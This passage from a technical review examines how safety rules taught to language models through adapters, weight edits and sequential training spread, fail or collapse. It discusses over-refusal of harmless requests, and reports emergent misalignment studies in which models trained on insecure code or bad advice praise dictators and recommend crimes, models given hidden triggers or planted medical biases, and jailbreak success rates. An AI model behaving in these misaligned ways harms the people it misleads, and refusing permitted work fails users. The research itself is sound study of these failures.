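Suppose the push toward refusal is $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$. Let $x_1$ be 1 for a dangerous request and 0 for a harmless one. Let $x_2$ be 2 if the request contains the word "bomb" and 0 if it doesn't, so the word leaves a stronger mark on the layer than the danger does. In the training data, every dangerous request contains the word and no harmless one does. A full push on the dangerous examples then requires only

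$$a_1 + 2a_2 = 1$$

Many pairs of coefficients satisfy this. Gradient descent on a linear layer that starts at zero finds the smallest pair, $a_1 = 0.2$ and $a_2 = 0.4$.

| Request | Push toward refusal | Push after adding one bath-bomb example |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, with the word | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dangerous, without the word | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Harmless, with the word | 0.8 | 0 |
| Harmless, without the word | 0 | 0 |

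The first update fits its training data perfectly but still makes both errors. A higher rank wouldn't help, because nothing in the data shows which feature matters. Adding one harmless question about bath bombs to the data helps, because it requires $2a_2 = 0$ and therefore $a_1 = 1$. Adding a dangerous request without the word would work equally well. In a real model, many features correlate with the condition, so the training data need contrasting examples for each of them.

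### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known case of spillover is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. Afterwards the model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to code. The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. It was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The broad effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course,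 so the model had apparently learned from the implied intent as well as the code.

The effect also appears with adapters. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) repeated the original recipe for a rank-32 adapter on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Misaligned answers made up 6.6% of the coherent ones, close to the 4.7% that Betley and colleagues reported for that model.

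Turner, Soligo and colleagues then showed in 2025 that rank 1 is enough, using training data made up of bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the setup on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice and a single rank-1 adapter with a large scale factor. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions, and the share of misaligned answers jumped soon after training began. A rank-1 update changes a layer's output along the same direction for every input, so it can't store a separate change for each subject. It more likely strengthened something general that the model already contained.

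Other kinds of narrow data have similar effects. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training GPT-4o on wrong advice in any of several fields misaligned it more than training it on insecure code, and subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained models to stop refusing in one narrow area, such as cybersecurity, and the models also gave misaligned answers elsewhere. This matters for safety patches because a developer may want to relax a rule that makes a model refuse too much.

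The broadest measurements come from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained rank-32 adapters for eight open models on thirteen datasets and tested eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. For each dataset, they left out test prompts on the subject of the training data. If the base model misbehaves at rate $r$ and the fine-tuned model at rate $r'$, the shift is

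$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

so a rise from 50% to 65% counts as 0.3. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of the Ministral figure may reflect lost ability, since that model's scores on ordinary tests also fell by nearly seven points.

Domingues and colleagues also asked their models the eight questions from the original study. Many pairs of adapters had identical scores, but 68% of those pairs differed by more than 0.20 in their shift on at least one kind of misbehavior. Adapters trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions on average, yet their shift on discrimination was 0.18. A developer who checks a safety patch with a few standard questions could easily miss such spillover.

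### When narrow training stays narrow

Schreiber and Goldstein compared insecure with secure code on twelve open models, again with rank-32 adapters. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did so in one run. Schreiber and Goldstein found larger models more susceptible. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the results don't directly conflict.

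Stopping training early often kept the effect narrow. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40 without significant misalignment, which appeared only with further training. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task and was still aligned. GPT-4o's fine-tuning service doesn't provide checkpoints, but lowering the learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance.

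Early stopping worked much less well when models were trained on reckless medical advice. All twelve became misaligned, on average after 39% of the training, and no checkpoint had learned 90% of the task with its alignment unchanged. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the subject matter, because advice that endangers patients overlaps with test questions about harm, while code does not. A weapons rule is probably more like the medical case, because the harmless questions it is most likely to affect by mistake are also about weapons.

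Mixing ordinary data into training can hide misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat. On the standard questions, at most 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for answers in a code-like template, a model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Code-related cues could also bring back misbehavior after a model was trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations.

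In a second experiment, the training recipes contained a poisonous ingredient only if they also contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The model had learned a condition that fitted the data but was broader than whether a recipe contains fish.

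### Cues and reworded requests

In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) measured what happens when the wording of a learned condition changes. Saxena trained rank-32 adapters for three models on harmful medical advice. Every training example included an instruction to put the answer between two tags, and none were harmless. On unrelated questions, the adapters gave misaligned answers 12 to 23% of the time with the instruction and at most 1% of the time without it. Adapters trained on the same advice without any cue gave misaligned answers 9.5 to 23.5% of the time. The misalignment had come to depend almost entirely on the formatting cue, much as behavior depends on the stronger feature in the two-feature example.

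Rewording the instruction on Qwen2.5-14B cut the rate from 21.8% to 11.2%, and a vaguer version cut it to 10.0%. Saxena takes this as evidence that the model responds to the instruction's meaning, because a trigger tied to exact wording would have stopped working altogether. But for a safety rule, losing half the effect to a simple paraphrase would be a serious failure. Another instruction, to begin with a phrase about a duck, stayed as effective in several variants and became more effective in one, so robustness to rewording has to be measured for each condition.

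These experiments taught misbehavior, so they are only indirect evidence about safety rules. If all the dangerous requests in a safety dataset were short, in English and in a single message, the adapter might similarly tie refusal partly to those features and refuse less reliably in long or multilingual conversations. The adapters that Mou and colleagues trained to resist jailbreaks are more direct evidence, and they still let between 0.45% and 7.8% of attacks succeed. If attempts were independent, a user who made twenty would have a 9% chance of succeeding at least once at the lower rate and an 80% chance at the higher one.

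### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is the form of spillover that users notice most. Mou and colleagues observed it after full fine-tuning on safety data alone. This training also pushed the MMLU scores of their Llama and Mistral models well below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions, so the models must have been failing to give usable answers to ordinary exam questions. The LoRA adapters didn't cause this collapse, but Mou and colleagues didn't test them on harmless requests that look dangerous.

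The emergent misalignment studies don't fill that gap. Domingues and colleagues measured average changes in refusal rate between −6.3 and +3.8 percentage points, but they had trained the models on harmful data, and the models should have refused many of the test prompts. A proper test would pair each dangerous request with the most similar harmless one possible and compare the answers to both with the base model's.

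Even a low rate of over-refusal matters because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous, and an adapter refuses 99% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it correctly refuses 99, misses one, and wrongly refuses 999. About ten refusals in eleven are therefore mistakes, which developers leave out if they report only the 99%.

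### The same behavior from different training

Researchers have compared training methods most carefully on model organisms, models deliberately trained to show some odd or unwanted behavior so that others can practice detecting it. They found that two models can display a taught behavior equally often and still differ greatly in other ways.

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models that both succeed at a planted behavior about 71% of the time. One answers ordinary questions normally, while the other repeats itself. Wang et al. also retrained 80 released adapters that make a small Gemma model follow a hidden decision rule, such as one for when to buy a car. The released adapters, which came from supervised training, had 86% of the base model's chat quality, and a judge could often tell their written reasoning from the base model's. Retraining with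 DPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, repaired much of the damage.

Wang and colleagues then trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B to show one of three medical biases, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients. The training data included 1,500 cases with the relevant patient feature and 500 without it, in which the model had to keep its original answer. These contrasting cases helped the model show the bias only when the feature was present. Among adapters that did this, those trained with DPO kept more of the base model's medical accuracy than those from supervised training, by 10 to 17% of the base model's score. Adding general chat data made the model's reasoning less like the base model's in all six comparisons, because the model picked up the style of the chat data. Weakening a trained adapter was more useful. One adapter's side effects shrank as its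 strength fell, and it kept its full effect at 80% strength, but at 60% the bias was no longer reliable.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, taught small models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the quirk appeared about equally often. Outside its intended context, the quirk appeared in 0.14% of answers on average and never in more than 1.0%. When they put the quirk into the prompt instead, the rate was as high as 12.5% for some models, even after they revised the prompts. Training can therefore produce a sharper boundary than a written instruction. The low rates partly reflect their efforts to limit spillover. Their test also counted only the quirk itself, so it would not have detected a broader change such as emergent misalignment.

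The internal traces of the quirks varied widely. An interpretability tool identified the quirk in 41% of attempts on directly trained models, but in only 16% on models that learned the same quirk by imitating another model's answers. Models that do equally well on the intended prompts may therefore not have learned the behavior in the same way. These tests don't show whether the internal differences predict where a rule will fail.

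### Rank, data or shortcut

Drake and Eberstadt provide the best evidence that too little rank causes spillover. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code at four ranks and sampled 800 answers at each rank.

| Rank | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 93% |

Full fine-tuning left only about 0.3% of answers misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update lacks the capacity to learn a change specific to insecure code, so it strengthens a general "misaligned persona" that the model already has. But the 7B and 14B models didn't show this pattern, and about 2% or less of their answers were misaligned at every rank. Even full fine-tuning on bad medical advice misaligned about 22% of answers. Higher rank helped with one model and one kind of data, so it can't be a general remedy.

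Narrow data can't fully explain broad misalignment either. When Domingues and colleagues trained adapters on the same narrow prompts with good answers, almost no misalignment appeared. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) spread a fixed amount of bad advice over four subjects instead of one, and broad misalignment increased by more than a simple combination of the four separate weight updates could explain.

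The third explanation is that training rewards a shortcut. If acting like a careless or malicious adviser reduces the prediction error on every example, training doesn't push the model to restrict that behavior to one subject. Consistent with this, Nadaf found that blocking a small set of persona directions throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. The blocked model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice, which would be expected if the advice and the broader misalignment relied on the same directions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) and found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned.

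The shortcut explanation fits the most results, but not all. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona direction while training it on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. Early stopping worked on code, which also shows that a model can learn most of a task without the shortcut. The most likely explanation is that the data determine which shortcuts work, training favors the easiest one, and rank sometimes affects which one is easiest.

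One experiment could separate the three explanations. A researcher would teach the same refusal rule at ranks 1, 8 and 64 and with full fine-tuning, using three datasets of equal size: narrow examples only, narrow examples with unrelated chat, and narrow examples with harmless near-matches and reworded dangerous requests. Each combination would be trained twice, once with ordinary supervised training and once with an added penalty for changed answers on harmless inputs. After confirming that all the models follow the rule equally well on familiar requests, the researcher would compare how often they refuse new harmless requests and how often they answer new dangerous ones. If rank is the problem, both errors should shrink as rank rises, whatever the data. If the data are too narrow, unrelated chat should help even at rank 1. If the models have learned a shortcut, unrelated chat should do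 little, and the contrasting examples should help most because the shortcut gives the wrong answer on them. Comparing the two training methods would show how much of the spillover onto harmless requests a change of objective can remove without new data.

### From one rule to many

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that were each taught a single behavior. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehavior, but each adapter learned from a single dataset. Nadaf's mixture of four subjects comes closest to a set of rules, but all four subjects taught the same disposition, so they could reinforce one another when unrelated rules might not.

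Small errors could add up quickly in a larger set of rules. The submarine-style quirks affected an average of 0.14% of unrelated inputs. If fifty rules each did so independently, together they would affect about 7% of unrelated inputs. At 1% each, they would affect about 39%. The total would be lower if the rules tended to affect the same inputs, and could be higher if training them together made each rule apply more broadly.

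Adding rules can also make it clearer where each one applies. A rule to explain how to clean a hunting rifle adds harmless examples that resemble the requests prohibited by a rule against helping convert one to automatic fire. A detailed weapons policy with fifty rules might therefore have less spillover than a single broad instruction to refuse, if the training data include cases where similar requests require different answers under neighboring rules.

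## What happens when edits accumulate in the same weights

Repeated edits to the same weights can ruin a model, but the number of edits only partly determines when. In sequences of 10,000 edited facts, some methods ruin the model within a few hundred edits, while others leave its general ability almost intact. The order of the edits and the number applied at once also matter. Nearly all of this evidence comes from editing facts, and only part of it applies to behavioral rules.

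### Writing a fact into a layer

Most of these methods treat part of the model as a store of keys and values. An MLP block contains two large matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear step, turns the block's input into a list of numbers, the key $k$. The second, $W$, turns the key into a value $Wk$, which the block adds to the model's internal state. In Llama-3-8B, a key has 14,336 numbers and a value has 4,096. To make the model answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, an editor records the key at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", searches for a value $v$ that produces the answer "Rome", and changes $W$ so that $k$ retrieves $v$.

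Meng, Bau and colleagues did this for single facts with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which they introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). A simplified version of the update is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^T}{k^Tk}$$

Multiplying this matrix by $k$ gives exactly the missing correction, $v - Wk$. The update has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA update, but a formula supplies it directly. Its effect on any other key $q$ is

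$$\Delta W q = \frac{k^Tq}{k^Tk}\,(v - Wk)$$

so the edit disturbs every answer whose key overlaps with $k$. If $q$ is as long as $k$ and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.1, $q$ receives a tenth of the correction meant for the Eiffel Tower. That may do no harm. But after 1,000 edits with the same overlap and equally large corrections, the disturbance adds up to about three full corrections if they point in unrelated directions, and to a hundred if they all point the same way.

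The actual ROME formula reduces the overlap by tilting the update away from directions that common keys use. Even so, Meng and colleagues meant it as a research tool for one fact at a time. Their next method, MEMIT, handles about a hundred times as many edits as earlier ones, according to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). Let the columns of $K_1$ be the keys of the new facts, those of $V_1$ their values, and those of $K_0$ a large sample of keys whose values should stay the same. MEMIT minimizes

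$$\|(W+\Delta W)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\Delta W K_0\|^2$$

The first term is the error on the new facts, and the second is the disturbance of old ones. With $R = V_1 - WK_1$, the solution is

$$\Delta W = RK_1^T\,(K_1K_1^T + \lambda K_0K_0^T)^{-1}$$

A larger $\lambda$ protects old knowledge better but stores the new facts less exactly. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME avoids this trade-off for its single fact because it requires the fact to be stored exactly and minimizes only the disturbance to old knowledge.

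### What a null space protects

AlphaEdit, the method that Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AlphaEdit*, replaces the compromise with a restriction on where an update may act. It collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and finds the directions in key space that these keys barely use. A matrix $P$ then removes every other direction from the update. Since $PK_0$ is close to zero,

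$$(W + \Delta W P)K_0 \approx WK_0$$

and the layer's output for the sampled facts hardly changes, however large the update is. This is the same idea as protecting a single input in a small linear layer, applied to thousands of dimensions. AlphaEdit also penalizes changes to the values of facts from earlier edits.

AlphaEdit's protection covers only the sample and keys that resemble it. After 2,000 edits in batches of 100, Llama-3-8B ranked the new answer above the old one for 98.9% of the edits with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT, where chance is 50%. But on closely related facts that should have stayed the same, the model's score fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit.

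Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got almost the same figures, then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. The longer sequences also weakened the models' refusals on XSTest, a set of dangerous requests and harmless ones that resemble them. AlphaEdit uses a sample of Wikipedia facts to choose which directions to protect, so there is little reason to expect it to protect refusals. A developer could add keys from dangerous requests and similar harmless ones to the sample, but every protected direction leaves less room for edits.

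### Growing weights and sudden collapse

Models edited many times in sequence tend to degrade gradually and then fail suddenly. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli described this pattern in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). As they edited the 2021 model GPT-J one fact at a time, its answers about neighboring facts steadily got worse and it lost some earlier edits. With the editing method ROME, a single further edit could then disable the model. With MEMIT, the model forgot about a third as many facts and was less vulnerable to such edits.

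Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*. They split the MLP matrices of Llama-3-8B into directions of different strength. The strongest directions, which account for 5% of the total strength, were enough to recover about 63% of the model's performance on language-understanding tests. Random changes to these directions did severe damage, while equally large changes to the weakest directions did almost none.

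Zhang and colleagues then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds. Performance held for about ten rounds and had almost vanished by the twentieth, when the strongest directions were nearly perpendicular to the original ones. But the overall similarity of the strong directions dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance was already falling, so the timing alone doesn't establish what caused the decline.

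A method called REVIVE provides better evidence. It removes from each update every component that reads from or writes to the strongest directions. The table shows its effect on one layer of GPT-J during 10,000 edits with MEMIT. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

| Edits | Norm with MEMIT alone | Norm with MEMIT and REVIVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.5 | 105.5 |
| 2,000 | 5,590 | 153.6 |
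| 4,000 | 8,650 | 156.5 |
| 6,000 | 13,012 | 159.3 |
| 8,000 | 13,872 | 161.4 |
| 10,000 | 20,947 | 163.5 |

Without protection, the norm grew almost 200-fold, but the sum of the weights' absolute values grew less than sixfold, so a small share of the weights must account for most of the norm's growth. With protection, over four fifths of the growth came in the first 2,000 edits.

REVIVE also helped preserve general ability. On Llama-3-8B, language-understanding scores fell close to zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT alone and after 8,000 with AlphaEdit alone. Editors combined with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of the original performance after 10,000 edits, and their advantage in edit success persisted at 20,000. However, edits still affected closely related facts. With MEMIT and REVIVE, the score on those facts was 62.2% after 10,000 edits, down from 89.7% in the unedited model. A developer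 who protects a model's general ability this way can still end up with rules that apply too broadly.

Successive edits may also reuse the same weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing*, followed ten edits to a model that handles images and text. The early edits changed varied sets of weights, but the later ones kept changing the same small set, mostly in the same direction. Ten edits with one older editing method are weak evidence for a general law. Still, this pattern would be dangerous because updates in the same direction accumulate faster. If 10,000 updates of equal size all point the same way, their sum is 10,000 times the size of one, compared with 100 times if they are at right angles to one another.

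### Accounting for earlier edits

Much of the growth depends on how an editor treats earlier edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) compares three approaches. A history-agnostic editor computes each update as if it were the first. A history-regularized editor, such as AlphaEdit, adds a penalty for changing earlier edits. A batch-equivalent editor produces the same weights as it would by making all the edits at once.

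Liu and colleagues prove that the norm can grow in proportion to the number of edits $t$ under the history-agnostic approach and in proportion to $\log t$ under the history-regularized one. It stays below a fixed limit under the batch-equivalent approach. In an example from their proof, the layer has a single weight, every edit uses the same key and requires a correction of 1, and the protected knowledge counts as much as one edit.

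- The history-agnostic editor adds 1/2 each time, for a total of 5,000 after 10,000 edits.
- The history-regularized editor adds $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, for a total of about 8.8.
- The batch-equivalent editor keeps the total at $t/(t+1)$, which never reaches 1.

The regularized editor shrinks its steps but still repeats a correction that the weights already contain. The batch-equivalent editor subtracts what earlier edits have contributed:

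$$D_{\text{new}} = D + (c - Dk)\,k^TA^{-1}$$

Here $D$ is the total change from all earlier edits, $k$ is the key of the next fact, $c$ is the correction this fact would need in the original model, and $A$ combines the keys of the protected knowledge and of all edits, including the new one. The term in parentheses is the part of the correction still missing.

Liu and colleagues tested the approaches on 10,000 edits, applied one at a time. The history-agnostic editors failed within a few hundred edits. The history-regularized ones lasted for thousands, but the norm under regularized MEMIT rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as its performance dropped. The proofs assume that keys and corrections stay limited in size. Once the weights grow, keys and corrections can grow with them and make the next update larger, which may explain the sudden collapse.

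Batch-equivalent MEMIT avoided this. On Qwen3-8B, the success rate fell only from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000, and MMLU from 72.5% to 70.5%. The edited model did much worse on reworded prompts, giving the new answer for just 49% of paraphrases after 10,000 edits. Liu and colleagues use a stricter test than Fang and colleagues, since the new answer has to be the model's top choice.

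The guarantee holds only for a single layer, or for several layers that the editor treats independently, and only if the editor keeps the original weights. Because of rounding errors, three ways of computing the same formula gave success rates of 91.3%, 88.2% and 81.2% after 10,000 edits. The best one recalculated the total change from the original weights at every step, and the worst repeatedly updated its previous results.

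Low-rank adapters have the same problem. When Liu and colleagues trained a new rank-8 LoRA adapter for every edit and merged it into the model, the success rate was zero by 300 edits on all three models they tested this way.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyze a different remedy, lifelong normalization, in *More Edits, More Stable*. For each edit, the editor calculates a gradient, the direction in which the layer's output should move. It then subtracts the running average of all gradients so far and rescales the result by their typical spread. The resulting gradient is mostly specific to that edit, so updates stay limited in size and nearly perpendicular to one another.

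Ma and colleagues found that the second half of a 20,000-edit sequence worked better when it followed the first half than when it was run alone, because the running averages were more accurate. After 500,000 edits with their editor, StableEdit, in batches of 100, Llama-3-8B still answered 72% of edited questions correctly.

When Ma and colleagues removed the normalization in an ablation on Mistral-7B, the updates became too small to have any effect. They describe the result as a collapse, but the model hadn't broken. Its success rate after 20,000 edits was 39.1%, down from 78.9% with normalization but the same as the unedited model's, and the other scores also returned to their starting values.

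### Perfect edits in a broken model

An editing method can pass the standard editing tests and still severely damage a model's general abilities. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to two models with several methods. In three of the five pairings of model and method, MMLU accuracy fell to about the 25% expected from guessing: AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B (27.5%), MEMIT on Mistral-7B (24.3%) and an aggressive LoRA setting on Mistral-7B (21.3%). In all of these runs, edit success stayed at 1.00, and the usual test of neighboring facts showed nothing unusual.

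Both results are possible because this study measures edit success by comparing only two candidate answers. A model passes if it gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it can no longer answer ordinary exam questions. A safety test has the same limitation if it only checks whether refusing has become more probable than complying.

Anand also applied the same 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B in different ways, and the table gives the MMLU score after each run. Judging by their labels, two of the runs used batches of 50 and 200.

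| Method | MMLU after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|
| No edits | 62.8% |
| MEMIT, three different orders | 60.5%, 61.0%, 57.3% |
| AlphaEdit, three different orders | 27.5%, 24.5%, 51.8% |
| AlphaEdit, batches of 50 | 22.8% |
| AlphaEdit, batches of 200 | 57.5% |

Judging by the gaps between scores, the test seems to have had 400 questions, so differences of two or three points mean little. But changing only the order moved AlphaEdit's score by 27 points, and larger batches apparently prevented most of the damage. After 100 edits, every AlphaEdit run was still within about a point of the unedited model.

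The number of edits at which AlphaEdit breaks down varies widely between studies. It broke down by 1,000 edits in most of Anand's runs, at around 2,000 when Liu and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B one fact at a time, and at 8,000 when Zhang and colleagues used batches of 100. Anand also sampled 20,000 items of protected knowledge instead of the usual 100,000, which may have contributed to the early failures.

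The study's main subject is damage that MMLU doesn't detect. Anand gave the models passages that agreed or disagreed with facts they knew, all of them facts that no edit had touched. For each one, the test compared the probability of the model's remembered answer with that of a rival answer:

$$M = \log P(\text{rival answer}) - \log P(\text{remembered answer})$$

A model that weighs evidence well should have a large margin when the choice is clear and a small one when it is doubtful. After 1,000 edits with a gentler LoRA setting, Qwen's MMLU score was unchanged at 62.8%. But the spread of its margins on passages with false claims had shrunk by 36%, and a large margin was a much less reliable sign that the model had chosen correctly. Random weight changes of the same size had almost none of this effect. Even random changes that cut MMLU to 37% did less harm to the model's ability to weigh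 evidence than MEMIT edits that left MMLU at 60.5%.

The damage also appeared in a more realistic test, where the model had to answer questions from retrieved documents. Accuracy fell from 59% to 47% with the gentle LoRA setting and to 45% with MEMIT. The test was deliberately hard, since every question came with a correct, an outdated and a misleading document. The LoRA edits made the model more likely to stick with remembered answers, while the MEMIT edits made it more likely to accept what the documents said, so adjusting the model to rely more or less on documents wouldn't fix both.

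This kind of damage could be serious for safety rules, because many of them depend on how a model treats claims in its input, such as a user's statement that they are a doctor or a statement on a web page that the operator has approved a request. Nobody has tested whether edits to facts also weaken those judgments, and a stable MMLU score can't rule it out.

### Is decline inevitable?

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that editing weights has fundamental limits. They look at a layer's hidden states, the lists of numbers it produces for different inputs. These vary greatly along some directions and hardly at all along others. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest direction is about four million times as strong as the weakest. If an edit shifts the hidden state by $c_k$ along direction $k$, the shift relative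 to normal variation is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the direction and $n$ is the number of sampled inputs. A small shift along a weak direction can therefore exceed everything that normally happens there. If $T$ edits all push the same way, the distortion grows $T$-fold.

A large relative change may be harmless, though. The weak directions may carry nothing important, and Ren and colleagues don't assume that they carry anything important. REVIVE moves edits into the weak directions of the weight matrices. These differ from the weak directions of hidden states, but the method's success suggests that weak directions can absorb a lot of change. Across sequences of edits, larger distortion went with worse recall for ROME and MEMIT (correlations of −0.86 and −0.96), but AlphaEdit showed no reliable relationship (−0.20).

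The $T$-fold growth is also a worst case. Batch-equivalent editing limits the total change to the weights, and lifelong normalization keeps updates from aligning. Ren and colleagues tested neither method, and they present their theory as a hypothesis that others can refute. The evidence better supports a limit on particular methods than a limit on editing in general.

Their experiments are harder to dismiss because the model had to write out its answer and a second model judged the meaning. After a sequence of edits with AlphaEdit, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters got 46% of the edited facts right. A system that left the weights alone and retrieved the new facts from a text store got 90%. On questions that required reasoning from a new fact, AlphaEdit scored 8% and the retrieval system scored 45%. In some cases, the edit produced the right next word, but the model's written reasoning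 then led back to the old fact. A safety edit that changes only how a reply begins could fail the same way.

### From edited facts to safety rules

Fact edits are least comparable to safety rules in the condition that triggers them. An edited fact has a subject, so an editor can take its key from one token, but a rule against weapons advice has no such token. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies ROME to moral judgments, uses the last token of the phrase that describes the action. That gives a key for one wording of one action, whereas a rule needs keys for many actions and for the harmless requests closest to them. If twenty keys were enough for each rule, fifty rules would need 1,000 edits, the number at which AlphaEdit's MMLU score ranged from 23% to 58% in Anand's runs. Training on examples may cover a condition more efficiently than adding keys one at a time.

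Each fact also has one right answer, usually different from the others, while many safety rules share a response. That makes the rules easier to store but could make sequential editing riskier. Forty edits toward refusal change the weights in much the same direction, so a history-agnostic editor could produce a model that refuses almost everything. An editor that first checks what the current model does would make smaller changes once refusal has become more likely. Lifelong normalization could instead cause too little refusal, because it subtracts whatever the edits have in common, and for refusal rules that shared part may be what the model needs to learn.

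Each ROME edit in these experiments has rank 1, but the total change is not a low-rank update. The sum of 10,000 edits can have any rank up to 4,096 in Llama-3-8B, the full rank of the matrix. So 10,000 surviving edits don't show that a rank-16 adapter could hold as many. Reusing directions might cause more trouble in a fixed adapter, because every rule must share the same few. The method of Li and colleagues is closer to that case because it writes all edits into one low-rank product $BA$. It freezes $A$, changes only $B$, and makes smaller changes along directions that earlier edits have used heavily.

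Even the most stable methods fall well short of the reliability a set of safety rules needs. With a 91.3% success rate per edit and independent failures, all fifty edits in a set would hold only about 1% of the time. This estimate excludes any further failures caused by rewording requests.

Order and update method should also matter for behavioral constraints, because their importance comes from adding dependent changes to shared weights, not from anything special about facts. A report that a model took 1,000 changes is hard to interpret without their order, the batch size and the method. A developer should try several orders, because a single successful sequence may have been lucky. After each addition, the developer should compare the model with the original on the rules, general ability and how it weighs conflicting claims.

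Developers who write rules one at a time can also apply them all together, by keeping the original weights and the full list of rules and rebuilding the whole update whenever the list changes. For ROME-style edits, the batch-equivalent formula does this with little compute. A LoRA adapter has no such formula, so rebuilding it means training again on the examples for every rule.

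## Training constraints one after another

Training a model on new material often erases rules it learned earlier, even when the new material doesn't contradict them. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained low-rank adapters on five ordinary subjects in turn, and the model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 24.9. Retraining on the examples for every rule would avoid most of this loss, but a company that customizes a released model rarely has the developer's examples. Several methods protect old behavior with few or no old examples. The best slow the loss considerably, but their experiments measure safety with an overall score, not rule by rule.

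### How new training undoes old training

Training moves the weights in small steps that lower the loss on the current examples. The gradient is the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so each step goes the opposite way. If $g_{old}$ and $g_{new}$ are the gradients for an old and a new rule and $\eta$ is the step size, a step on the new rule changes the old rule's loss by about

$$-\eta\; g_{old}\cdot g_{new}$$

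Training on the new rule lowers the loss on the old rule when their gradients point in similar directions and raises it when they point in opposing directions.

Suppose an adapter has only two weights. A developer first trains a pharmacy assistant to decline dosing plans above the daily maximum, and the loss for this rule falls fastest in the direction $(1, 0)$. Later the developer trains the assistant to give fuller medical answers, and that loss falls fastest in the direction $(-0.6,\ 0.8)$. If both losses have a slope of 1, a step of length 0.1 in the new direction lowers the new loss by 0.1 and raises the old one by 0.06. In joint training, dosing examples in the next batch would push the first weight back up, but sequential training no longer includes those examples.

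The formula holds only for small steps. Once a model has learned the old rule well, the gradient for that rule is close to zero, so the first steps of new training do it little harm. After that, the damage grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, and fastest in the directions the old rule is most sensitive to. A developer who tests the old rule only early in the new training may miss this later damage.

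### Does LoRA forget less?

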